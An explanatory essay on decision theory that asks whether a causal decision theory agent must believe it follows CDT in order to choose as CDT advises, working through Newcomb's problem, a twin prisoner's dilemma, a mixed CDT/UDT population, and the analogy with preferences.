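# Must a Causal Decision Theory Agent Reason About Its Own Decision Theory?

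## What do the three theories say, and what is it to follow one?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. Much of the work on it concerns cases where a choice is evidence of something it does not cause, and philosophers disagree about whether that evidence should count. According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act it would be most glad to learn it had performed. According to functional decision theory (FDT), a more recent rival, it should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

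An agent might follow any of these theories. It is less obvious whether the agent has to know which one it follows and reason from that knowledge. "I follow CDT" could be a premise in its deliberation, or it could belong only in an outsider's description of how the agent chooses. Here, an agent's "decision-theoretic identity" means the fact that it follows one decision theory and not another. To find out what role that fact plays in deliberation, we first need to see what goes into each theory's calculations.

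### Expected utility

An agent's credence in a proposition is its degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. Its utility for an outcome is a number that measures how much it values that outcome. (The examples below treat one dollar as one unit of utility. Most people don't value money this way, but the simplification is harmless here.) The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. So a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and nothing otherwise, is worth 60 cents to someone whose credence in rain is 0.6. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* calculates fair betting prices this way.

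The weights are hard to choose because the probability of an outcome can depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, and concludes that he shouldn't study. He ignores the fact that studying makes a pass more likely. Suppose a pass is worth 10 to him, the effort of studying subtracts 1, and his chance of passing is 80% if he studies and 30% if he doesn't. Then the expected utility of studying is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7, and that of not studying is 0.3 × 10 = 3.

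The student thought he had a dominance argument. One act dominates another if it does better in every state that the acts do not affect. Studying affects whether he passes, so he had no such argument.

"The probability of passing if he studies" can be read in two ways. It could be the conditional probability P(pass and study) / P(study), which measures how good a sign his studying is that he will pass. Or it could measure how far studying would help to cause a pass. The two readings lead to the same advice for the student, but they can lead to different advice when one event is evidence for another without causing it. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some reason to expect heads on the next toss, although the first toss has no effect on the second.

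### Newcomb's problem

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, described a case where the two readings lead to opposite advice. He named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who thought of it. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and she put the million in the closed box if she forecast that the agent would take only that box, but left it empty if she forecast that the agent would take both. She is right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all of this.

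| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts that Nozick tried the problem on friends and students. Nearly all found the answer obvious, but they split about evenly on what it was. Professional philosophers also disagree, with 39% choosing two boxes and 31% choosing one in a 2020 survey.

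EDT uses the conditional probabilities. For an act A and states S,

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

where Σ means adding up over the states, P(S | A) is the agent's credence in S given that it does A, and u(A, S) is the utility of doing A when S holds. If the agent takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen that and filled it; if it takes two, she has probably foreseen that instead. The sums are:

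- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent therefore takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were far less accurate. If she is right with probability q whichever way the agent chooses, one box is worth 1,000,000q and two are worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q, so one box is better when q is above 0.5005. Lewis (1979) worked out this threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. A predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin toss is enough to make EDT conflict with dominance.

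Dominance applies here, unlike in the student's case, because the agent's choice has no effect on what is in the closed box, and taking two boxes pays $1,000 more in both columns of the table. Lewis (2012), in *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, objected that noncausal decision theory recommends an irrational policy of managing the news. According to Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, an agent who follows CDT tries to improve the world she is in, while one who follows EDT tries to give herself good news about it.

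Lewis's version of CDT replaces the states with dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a complete statement of how what the agent cares about depends causally on what it does. Writing K for these,

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

The important change is that each weight, P(K), is the agent's unconditional credence in K, which stays the same whichever act the agent is evaluating. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* lists the components of a decision problem on this approach: the available acts, the possible outcomes, the dependency hypotheses, and the agent's credences and utilities.

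What does a dependency hypothesis look like in practice? When it is a settled matter what each act would lead to, one can write it as a set of "if I did this, that would happen" statements, one per act, as Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, explains. In Newcomb's problem just two of them matter. Either the closed box is full, in which case the agent would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both; or it is empty, in which case the agent would get nothing by taking one and $1,000 by taking both. Let p be the agent's credence that the box is full. Then

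- One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
- Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Two boxes come out exactly $1,000 ahead, and p drops out of the comparison.

| Credence that the closed box is full | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |

EDT's value for one-boxing comes from the row of this table where the box is 99% likely to be full, and its value for two-boxing comes from the row where the box is 1% likely to be full. A causal decision theorist replies that the agent has one credence about the box when choosing, so both values must come from the same row.

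The K's must be dependency hypotheses, however, and it is easy to use other states by mistake. Suppose someone uses "the predictor is right" (credence 0.99) and "the predictor is wrong" (credence 0.01) in a sum of the same form as Lewis's. One box gets 0.99 × $1,000,000, which is $990,000. Two boxes get 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, which is $11,000. These are EDT's figures again, even though the formula looks like CDT's. Once the contents of the box are fixed, whether the predictor is right depends on what the agent now does, so the agent can't hold that constant while comparing the two acts. Lewis knew that the results of such a sum vary with the choice of states, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his restriction to dependency hypotheses as the remedy.

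Other causal decision theorists write the formula differently. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act, and they use her credences in those "would" statements as the weights. Gallow proves that this gives the same values as Lewis's sum if there is always a fact about what each act would lead to and the outcomes cover everything the agent cares about. Newcomb's problem meets both conditions, so either formula can be used here.

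FDT is the newcomer. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, keep a question about what leads to the best outcome but ask it of something other than the physical act. Their agent asks: "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?" The predictor made her forecast by modelling that very procedure. If its output is "one box", she has most likely filled the box; if its output is "two boxes", she has most likely left it empty. The FDT agent takes one box. (Turning the question into a formula takes a model of the agent's own procedure, and that is a longer story.)

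FDT therefore resembles EDT, but the two diverge when the correlation between act and outcome doesn't come from a model of the agent's decision procedure. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard EDT calculation, the agent refrains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, and so of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent would, because the lesion doesn't model anyone's decision procedure.

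One-boxers mostly leave with the million and two-boxers mostly don't. How much that should trouble a causal decision theorist is a separate dispute.

### A prisoner's dilemma between twins

Newcomb's predictor strikes many people as too far-fetched to learn from. The same structure turns up without her in the prisoner's dilemma, where two people in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs to one of them:

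| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Now let the other player be a psychological twin. The two think alike, they know that they do, and neither can influence the other.

If the agent is certain that its twin will choose as it does, then under EDT cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so the EDT agent cooperates. For CDT, let q be the agent's credence that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2q, and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 2q + 1. The CDT agent defects because defecting is worth 1 more for every value of q, just as taking two boxes was worth $1,000 more for every value of p. The FDT agent reasons that both players are running the same procedure, so the procedure's output will be both players' choice, and it cooperates.

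Lewis argues that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner. Each payoff in the table can be split into two parts. The agent gets 1 for defecting, whatever the twin does, which corresponds to the thousand in the clear box. It gets 2 if the twin cooperates, whatever the agent itself does, which corresponds to the million. The twin's choice plays the role of the prediction. Nobody needs to have made a forecast in advance, because the essential feature is that the agent has no effect on whether it gets the larger sum. Lewis points out that the ideal way to predict a person's choice would be to build a replica and see what it does in the same predicament. A fellow prisoner already serves as a replica, though usually a poor one.

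His threshold also carries over. In general, EDT and CDT disagree once the agent's estimate of the predictor's reliability, averaged over the two choices, exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger. For the boxes, r is 0.001 and the threshold is the earlier 0.5005. For the payoffs above, r is 1/2 and the threshold is 0.75, so an EDT agent cooperates only with someone it expects to match its choice more than three times in four.

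Lewis thought it rational for each prisoner to defect, however alike the two are and however certain they are of deciding alike, because neither's choice affects whether the other defects. He considered this the same view that two-boxers hold in Newcomb's problem, and said that people who cooperate because their partner thinks like them are one-boxers.

### Three things that "a CDT agent" can mean

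Yudkowsky and Soares use "CDT agent" for an agent that follows the prescriptions of causal decision theory, and the last few pages have used the term too. It covers at least three different conditions.

An agent may *match* CDT, meaning that its choices have the highest value on CDT's formula, however it made them. It may *calculate* as CDT directs, meaning that it chooses by weighing outcomes using its credences in dependency hypotheses. Or it may *believe* that it follows CDT.

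In some of the literature, an agent follows a theory as long as her choices match it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tradition of defining credences and utilities through representation theorems, which prove that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, such as transitivity, she chooses *as if* she were maximising expected utility for some set of credences and utilities. Those credences may differ from her actual ones. Someone muddled about bets might bet as though she gave heads a probability of 60%, even though past tosses have led her to a credence of 40%. The encyclopedia also distinguishes between using the rule to maximise expected utility as a procedure for making a decision and using it as a standard for judging a decision already made. An agent could always meet the standard without ever using the procedure.

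Believing that one follows a theory is a further step. An agent may know that her choices come from her beliefs and desires without knowing how, a point the philosopher Paul Horwich made against one defence of EDT. She may doubt that she maximises expected utility at all, let alone in the way CDT prescribes.

Three people in front of Newcomb's boxes will show how far apart these conditions can get.

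Ruth settles everything by the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares came up with the rule as an example of a bad decision theory: take whichever option comes first alphabetically. "Both boxes" comes before "one box", so Ruth takes both. She matches CDT on this occasion, with no thought for what causes what and no opinions about decision theory. (Rename the options and the match may vanish. For a sturdier one, give her a list, drawn up by a patient causal decision theorist, of what to do in every problem she will ever meet.)

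Omar has a credence of 0.3 that the closed box is full. He calculates that taking only that box is worth $300,000 and taking both is worth $301,000, so he takes both. He has done the calculation that causal decision theory prescribes, and his choice matches its recommendation. But Omar once skimmed an article on decision theory and became convinced that he is an evidential decision theorist, because he has always gone by the evidence.

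Nell is sure that she follows CDT. She has read Lewis and argues for taking two boxes. When she faces Newcomb's problem herself, she writes out what she thinks is Lewis's calculation, but uses "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" in place of the dependency hypotheses. She gets $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so she takes one. Neither her calculation nor her choice fits CDT, though she believes she follows it.

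Calculating doesn't guarantee matching either, since Omar could have dropped a digit in his last line and taken only one box. An agent also can't tell which theory it follows just from its past choices. Yudkowsky and Soares note that CDT, EDT and FDT give the same advice in everyday problems, where events correlate with an act only because the act causes them. Someone who never meets a predictor or a twin could therefore match all three for a lifetime.

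An agent can follow CDT by matching or by calculating. It can also believe falsely that it follows CDT, as Nell does, or lack that belief, as Omar does. Omar did fine without the belief, but his problem was easy because taking both boxes came out $1,000 ahead whatever his credence about the closed box. In other problems, the act that CDT's formula ranks best depends on the agent's credences about what someone has predicted it will do, and the agent might well form those credences by thinking about how it makes decisions. Does an agent have to believe that it follows CDT in order to calculate as CDT directs, or to choose as CDT advises?

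## Does CDT's calculation use a premise about the agent's own theory?

Readers of LessWrong, an online forum for discussing rationality, argued over this in the comments on Wei Dai's post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (13 September 2023). UDT stands for updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT that Dai originated. A UDT agent chooses the policy that looked best before it made its observations. Dai's post lists problems that UDT leaves open, including one about a few CDT agents among many UDT agents.

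One commenter asked how a CDT agent in that population would know that it was one, and suggested that it would be unsure and so have to be careful about introspection, in case it came across a thought suggesting that it was really a UDT agent. In *All of keith_wynroe's Comments + Replies*, keith_wynroe replied that the agent has nothing to be unsure about, because being a CDT agent just means evaluating decisions by their causal outcomes. Another commenter, Max H, disagreed, arguing that which theory an agent uses is a true or false proposition about the agent and the world, and that any mind, including the agent's own, can be more or less confident of it. keith_wynroe granted this but still saw no reason for the agent to use the proposition when deliberating, describing it as "a fact about how they will act in the decision", much like having a preference.

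The two agree that an agent can have a credence about which theory it follows, and Max H accepts that an agent doesn't have to reflect on the matter. They disagree about whether this credence could affect the agent's choice. Max H thought it could, because an agent might start out more than 99.999% sure that it is a CDT agent, then hit on a chain of thought that overturns this belief, and behave differently as a result. The last step, from the changed belief to the changed behavior, needs checking.

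### A few CDT agents among many UDT agents

In Dai's case, agents play a single prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Everyone knows roughly how many agents follow each theory, but not which one their partner follows. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the twins' game, and that 90% of the population are UDT agents, who cooperate, and 10% are CDT agents, who defect.

| | Partner is a UDT agent (90%) | Partner is a CDT agent (10%) | Average |
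|---|---|---|---|
| UDT agent | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| CDT agent | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |

The CDT agents do better by 1. Dai found this puzzling because many people had considered UDT a clear improvement on CDT, yet a CDT agent in this population would not want to become more like its neighbours.

The UDT agents go on cooperating because they expect a higher payoff from it. Each reasons that whatever its procedure outputs, every other agent running that procedure will do the same. Let s be the share of possible partners who run it. If the output is "cooperate", the agent meets a cooperator with probability s and expects 2s. If the output is "defect", all of its possible partners defect, and the agent gets 1 for certain. So it cooperates when s is above 1/2. When s is 0.9, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 1. If s were 0.1, cooperating would be worth 0.2, so the UDT agents would defect and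 everybody in the population would get 1.

By its own reckoning, a UDT agent can't get the 2.8 that the CDT agents get. If its procedure's output were "defect", there would be no cooperators left to take advantage of. (This assumes that the UDT agents are similar enough for their choices to match. People dispute whether small differences between them would break the match.)

So the UDT agent needs a value for s, and it can't estimate how many others share its procedure without some idea of what that procedure is. The CDT agent doesn't need s. If its credence that its partner will cooperate is c, then cooperating is worth 2c and defecting is worth 2c + 1, as in the twins' game. Defecting is worth more whatever the value of c, so the agent can choose without estimating c.

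The agent's belief about its own type could still legitimately affect c. Suppose the agent hasn't been told the proportions, and thinks the population is equally likely to be 90% or 60% UDT agents and that the UDT agents cooperate in either case. It also regards itself as a random member of the population, so its own type is evidence about the proportions. If it became sure that it was a UDT agent, its credence in the 90% population would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, and c would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. If it became sure that it was a CDT agent, that credence would fall to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, and c would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66.

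| What the agent believes about itself | Credence that its partner cooperates | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a UDT agent | 0.78 | 1.56 | 2.56 |
| It hasn't considered the matter | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| It is a CDT agent | 0.66 | 1.32 | 2.32 |

Suppose an agent that has been calculating as CDT directs, and believes it is a CDT agent, finds what looks like proof that it is a UDT agent. It includes this in its calculation. The value of defecting rises from 2.32 to 2.56, and the value of cooperating rises by the same amount, so the agent still defects.

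Learning that it is a UDT agent doesn't by itself change an agent's choice if the agent still uses CDT's calculation. Max H might say that a real agent would start to reason like a UDT agent once it learned that it was one. Perhaps it would, but it would then be using a different calculation, and nothing in CDT's formula would have made it switch. What an agent should do when it is unsure which theory to use is a further question.

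The CDT agent also gets its extra 1 whether or not it knows it is a CDT agent, because the gain comes from its partners being unable to tell it apart from the UDT agents.

### What goes into the calculation

Lewis's formula needs four inputs: the available acts, the dependency hypotheses, and the agent's credences and utilities. It doesn't need the premise "I follow CDT". For each act, the agent multiplies its credence in each dependency hypothesis by the utility of the act under that hypothesis and adds up the results, then takes the act with the largest total. An agent can do this without having a name for the procedure.

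Adding a premise about the agent's own theory would not help with the calculation. If Omar, who took both boxes after doing Lewis's sum, had written "I follow CDT" at the top of his sheet, he would still have had to do the sum to find out which act to take, and the extra line would have contributed nothing to it. He actually believed that he followed EDT, and he still got CDT's answer.

In a contrived case, the outcome can depend directly on the agent's theory. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor dislikes causal decision theorists and, before the choice, deducts $500 from the account of anyone she thinks is one. The agent now has a reason to wonder which theory it follows, since this bears on how much money it has. If its credence that it has lost the $500 is m, the expected value of each act falls by $500m. Taking two boxes is still better by $1,000, because taking one box can't change what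 has already happened to the agent's account.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, writes the expected utility of an act a in a way that makes room for such facts:

EU(a | x) = Σ P(a → o | x) × U(o)

Here o is a possible outcome, P(a → o | x) is the probability that a will lead to o, and x is all the relevant background information about the problem and the other players. If "I follow CDT" belongs anywhere in this formula, it belongs in x. But x contains only the evidence the agent happens to have, which might include the predictor's track record or a rumour about her methods. An agent with less evidence can use the same formula, though its expectations may be less accurate.

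Topper describes an agent for which x is almost empty, a robot vacuum cleaner that moves on a grid and has five possible actions: up, down, left, right and suck. Its programmer has given it beliefs, such as that sucking removes the dirt from its current square with probability 1, and the goal of clearing the grid in as few moves as possible. Topper uses the robot to show that EDT can work well on a simple problem. CDT's formula would give the same results, because the robot's actions are correlated only with their effects. The robot could use either theory with no beliefs about itself except which square it is on.

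Max H thinks an example like this proves little. One can always stipulate that an agent doesn't reflect on its own theory, but this may exclude human-like minds from the thought experiment. People are often unsure about their own preferences and about which decision theory they can or should use, and they consider that uncertainty when they choose. The objection is fair if only agents as simple as robot vacuum cleaners can do without the premise. So it's better to let the agent reflect as much as it likes and see whether its conclusions can change what it does.

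### When one act dominates

Take an agent in front of Newcomb's boxes that thinks about itself a great deal, and let q be its credence that it will take one box. It may have arrived at q by studying decision theory, by recalling its past choices or by reading its own source code. The predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way the agent chooses. So the closed box is full if the agent takes one box and she got it right, or if it takes two and she got it wrong. The agent's credence that the box is full should therefore be

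p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.98q

The expected values are:

- One box: $1,000,000 × (0.01 + 0.98q) = $10,000 + $980,000q
- Two boxes: the same amount plus $1,000, or $11,000 + $980,000q

Both values rise steeply with q. An agent that knows it follows CDT, and knows that CDT recommends two boxes, has a q near 0 and expects about $11,000 from taking both. An agent that calculates as CDT directs but is convinced that it follows EDT has a q near 1 and expects about $991,000. The false belief raises the agent's expected payoff by $980,000 but doesn't change its choice. Both agents take two boxes, and each most likely finds $1,000.

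The same thing happens wherever one act dominates another. Suppose that A pays more than B on every dependency hypothesis to which the agent gives any credence. Subtracting one expected utility from the other gives

U(A) − U(B) = Σ P(K) × [u(A, K) − u(B, K)]

Each difference in square brackets is positive. The credences are never negative and add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of positive numbers and must be positive, wherever the credences came from. An agent's belief about itself can shift credence among the hypotheses, which may change how much the agent expects to get, but it can't raise B's expected utility above A's.

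In Newcomb's problem, taking the clear box adds $1,000 whether the closed box is full or empty, so the average gain is always $1,000. In other cases, the gain can vary. Suppose a sealed envelope replaces the clear box, and the predictor puts $1,000 in it if she expects the agent to leave it, but only $100 if she expects the agent to take it along with the closed box. Taking the envelope then adds $1,000 when the closed box is full and $100 when it is empty, for an average of $100 + $900p, where p is the agent's probability that the closed box is full. If the agent is sure it will leave the envelope, p is 0.99 and the average gain is $991. If it is sure it will take the envelope, p is 0.01 and the average gain is $109, so the envelope is worth taking in both cases.

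The subtraction works only because CDT uses the same credences for both acts. EDT's weights change with the act, so its two sums have no common weights to factor out.

The result also doesn't cover an agent's beliefs about what she can cause, and these can change her choice. Suppose she thinks she might be able to alter the prediction after it has been made. This adds a dependency hypothesis on which she would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,000 by taking two, so taking two boxes no longer dominates. If her credence in the new hypothesis is t, taking one box has an expected advantage of $999,000t from that hypothesis and an expected disadvantage of $1,000(1 − t) from the others. CDT therefore tells her to take one box if t is above 0.001.

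But her belief is about what her actions can cause, and neither "I follow CDT" nor "I follow UDT" attributes any causal power to her. A UDT agent thinks it should choose as though its procedure's output settled both the prediction and the act. Someone can believe she is such an agent without believing that her actions can change the past.

None of this applies when neither act dominates, since the better act may then depend on the credences.

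### Does CDT leave out a model of the agent?

Topper objects that CDT has no model of its own decision function. A decision function, f, takes the description of a problem, x, and returns an act. Topper argues that a good one should be deterministic, always returning the same act for the same problem. (It may return "toss a coin", but then it does so every time.) This makes deliberation a little odd. If b is the best act and f always finds the best act, then f(x) = b. Yet to find b, the agent has to work out what would happen if it did some other act, c, and so has to ask what would follow if f(x) were c, which couldn't have been the case.

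According to Topper, each theory handles this by constructing an imaginary world. The agent starts from what it knows, adds the act it is evaluating, and adjusts the rest to fit. An EDT agent adjusts everything correlated with the act. A CDT agent changes only the act and whatever the act causes. FDT is somewhere in between.

Newcomb's problem shows why someone might think that CDT leaves something out. Suppose the predictor made her forecast by running f, and f returned "two boxes", so the closed box is empty. To evaluate taking one box, a CDT agent imagines doing so while the forecast stays the same and the closed box stays empty. In this imagined case, f returned "two boxes" when the predictor ran it, but the agent, which is supposed to be running f as well, takes one. If the agent's model contained a single function that determined both the forecast and the act, the two would have to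 match.

A causal decision theorist can accept this description and deny that anything is missing. A CDT agent can have a good model of f. It may have read its own source code, know that the predictor ran the same code, and have concluded that the closed box is almost certainly empty. All of this goes into x in Topper's notation and is reflected in the credences P(K) in Lewis's. But the agent doesn't suppose that the predictor's run of f would have gone differently if the agent were now to take one box, because the predictor ran f yesterday and the agent's act has no influence on what happened then.

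Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that taking both boxes guarantees an extra $1,000. This holds whether the agent knows nothing about f or knows exactly what f returned when the predictor ran it. For example, an agent that knows the closed box is empty gets $1,000 if it takes both boxes and nothing if it takes only the closed one.

Someone on Topper's side might object that the CDT agent is imagining an impossible world, where one function gives two different answers to one problem. A causal decision theorist can avoid this by supposing that f returned "two boxes" both times and that the agent's hand then did something else. Topper also concedes that the worlds all three theories imagine may be only conceptually possible. An FDT agent whose function in fact returns "two boxes", and who asks what would happen if it returned "one box", is supposing that a fixed mathematical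 function gives a different answer. So if imagining impossible worlds is a problem for CDT, it is at least as much of a problem for FDT.

Topper's test is to use whichever theory gets the most utility. Schwarz agrees that one-boxers usually leave with more money than two-boxers, but he denies that this makes them rational. Their larger winnings may be a reason to prefer FDT's way of using a self-model, but they aren't evidence that CDT agents can't have one.

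So the charge is correct about CDT's formula, which an agent can apply without representing its own decision function, as the vacuum cleaner could. The charge is wrong if it means that a CDT agent cannot know how it decides. A CDT agent and an FDT agent could know all the same facts about f and the predictor and still disagree about which of those facts to hold fixed when evaluating an act.

In the twins' game, a CDT agent that knows it follows CDT can use that knowledge to predict its payoff, but doesn't need it to choose. Suppose the agent is certain that it and its twin both follow CDT. To predict what the twin will do, it has to work out what CDT recommends. It compares the two acts, sees that defecting is worth 1 more whatever the twin does, and concludes that CDT recommends defecting. Only then can it predict that its twin will defect and that it will end up with 1 rather than 3. By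 that time, it has already finished the comparison it needed for its own choice.

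## Is following a decision theory like having a preference?

When a waiter offers tea or coffee to a woman who prefers tea, she orders tea without first consulting her credence in the proposition "I prefer tea to coffee". She may well have such a credence, and could report it if asked, but she doesn't need it to order. When keith_wynroe compared being a CDT agent to having a preference, the thought was that a CDT agent likewise weighs causal consequences without first checking that it is the sort of agent that does so.

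keith_wynroe added that the agent takes what it prefers because that is what having the preference means. This sounds like a claim about what preferences are, and economists and philosophers disagree about that.

### Patterns of choice and states of mind

On the revealed-preference view, which grew out of work by the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938, to prefer tea to coffee is to choose tea when one could have had coffee. Samuelson wanted to explain consumer demand without having to measure anyone's satisfaction. The statistician Leonard Savage gave choices under uncertainty a similar foundation in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In Savage's framework, as *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) describes it, an act maps each state of the world to a consequence, and the agent has preferences among acts but no control over the states. Savage's representation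 theorem shows that if these preferences satisfy certain axioms, they fit exactly one set of credences and one utility scale (apart from the choice of zero and unit).

An observer can use this to work out someone's credence without asking her. Suppose he offers her a choice between a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and a ticket that pays $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. He changes the number of red balls until she no longer minds which ticket she gets. If that happens at 60 red balls, her credence in rain is 0.6.

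If a preference is just a pattern of choices, it would be strange for the tea drinker to consult hers before ordering. Her order is part of that pattern, so checking whether she prefers tea would partly mean checking what she is about to order.

The rival view is that preferences are mental states that, together with beliefs, cause choices. One reason to hold it is that opposite preferences can lead to the same choice. A woman who prefers coffee might order tea because she thinks the coffee has run out. People also have preferences about things they will never get to choose, such as who wins a match on the other side of the world. A defender of revealed preference can reply that Savage's method fits beliefs and preferences together, and that we can ask what a person would choose if she could decide the match. But then her actual choices alone no longer determine what she prefers.

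On the mental view, the preference is separate from the choice, so we can't tell from the meaning of the word "preference" whether she has to know about the preference for it to affect her choice.

### Desires in the background

In "Backgrounding Desire" (1990), Philip Pettit and Michael Smith accept that a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, lies behind every intentional action. A desire is in the *background* of a decision if it is one of the beliefs and desires that produce the decision. It is in the *foreground* if the agent believes she has the desire, and this belief moves her because she regards satisfying the desire as a reason for her choice. They argue that desires are always in the background but only sometimes in the foreground.

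A woman sees a cyclist fall and runs over to him. Her desire to help injured people explains why she runs over while someone without that desire walks on. But if asked for her reason, she will point to the cyclist's injury. She doesn't reason that she has a desire to help and that running over would satisfy it. If she did, it would be natural for her to conclude that she would have no reason to stop on a day when she lacked the desire.

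A man who can't work because he keeps thinking about the chocolate in his kitchen has a desire in the foreground. He notices that he has a craving and that it will keep distracting him until he satisfies it, so he decides to eat the chocolate. He reasons about the craving much as he might reason about a headache. His desire to get his work done is in the background, and he can act on it without thinking about the desire itself.

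Pettit and Smith wrote about desires, but their distinction also applies to decision theories. CDT is in the background of a choice if the agent reaches the choice by calculating as CDT directs. It is in the foreground if the agent's belief that it follows CDT affects the choice. Omar calculated as CDT directs while convinced that he was an evidential decision theorist, so CDT was in the background, and his belief about himself did not affect his choice. When the predictor deducts $500 from the account of anyone she takes for a causal decision theorist, the agent has a reason to bring its theory into the foreground. But it considers its theory as the man at his desk considers his craving, as one more fact that affects the outcome. The agent still needs some way of calculating in the background to use that fact.

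So the preference analogy doesn't depend on the revealed-preference view. Someone who thinks preferences are brain states can agree that they usually work without the agent attending to them, and can say the same of a decision theory. Pettit and Smith's distinction shows that this is possible, but preferences and decision theories might still differ in three ways that matter.

### Utilities and the rule that combines them

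CDT's formula represents a preference for one outcome over another in the utilities, u(A, K). CDT itself is the rule for combining those utilities with credences, so the formula has no term for it.

An agent's preferences and its decision theory can change independently. If an agent facing Newcomb's problem stops caring about money and starts caring about pleasing the predictor, its utilities change, and the same decision theory may recommend a different act. If the agent instead switches from CDT to EDT, its utilities and credences stay the same, but the recommendation changes from taking two boxes to taking one.

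Preferences between *acts* also complicate the comparison, because they are an output of the calculation. The tea drinker's liking for tea is an input to her deliberation, and she arrives at a preference for ordering tea by following her decision theory.

This may count against the analogy, but it also suggests that a theory has even less need than a preference to appear among the agent's premises. In Lewis Carroll's short 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't accept its conclusion. Achilles asks him to grant that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The tortoise grants this, adds it to his list of premises, and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles has to ask for another premise, and then another, without end. The usual lesson is that adding a rule of inference as a premise isn't enough to reach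 the conclusion, because someone has to apply the rule.

An agent that added "I follow CDT" to its premises would face the same problem. However many such premises it adds, at some point it must simply go from comparing the acts to taking one.

Carroll's regress shows only that some rule must operate without being a premise, and that rule needn't be CDT. Imagine a robot whose background rule is to run whichever decision theory its settings file names and act on the result. The robot takes two boxes if the file contains "CDT", and one if someone changes the entry to "EDT". If we count the entry as the robot's belief about itself, the robot needs that belief in order to choose as CDT advises.

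Perhaps some people are a little like this robot. Someone who thinks of herself as a causal decision theorist may ask what a causal decision theorist would do, and then do it. But an engineer could build the CDT calculation directly into a robot with no settings file, and both robots would take two boxes. Both use the same CDT formula, so the first robot's need for a self-description comes from its design.

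### Reading a theory off choices

A waiter can learn that a customer prefers tea by watching what she orders for a week, but he would have much more trouble finding out whether she follows CDT or EDT.

EDT and CDT agree about everyday choices and can agree even about Newcomb's boxes. Huttegger first describes the boxes without a predictor, so nothing links the contents of the closed box to the choice. The probability that the closed box is full is then the same given either act, so EDT and CDT use the same weights and both recommend taking both boxes.

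Even with the predictor back, the customer's choice may not reveal which decision theory she follows. If she takes one box, she may be an EDT agent who trusts the predictor, a CDT agent who thinks there is a small chance that her choice can influence the prediction, or a CDT agent who would pay more than $1,000 to avoid feeling greedy.

| | If she follows EDT | If she follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | She thinks the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time | She thinks she may be able to affect the prediction, or she dislikes taking both boxes |
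| She takes two boxes | She thinks the predictor does little better than chance | She thinks the contents are beyond her influence, and she wants the extra $1,000 |

An observer who tries to apply Savage's method has the same trouble. If he takes "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as the states, no assignment of credences makes one-boxing the better act for someone who wants money, since two-boxing dominates. If he takes "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" as the states, a credence of 0.99 in the first fits her choice. But Savage's states have to be outside the agent's control, so using the second pair assumes that she thinks her choice can't affect whether the predictor is right, and he can't infer from her choice whether she thinks that.

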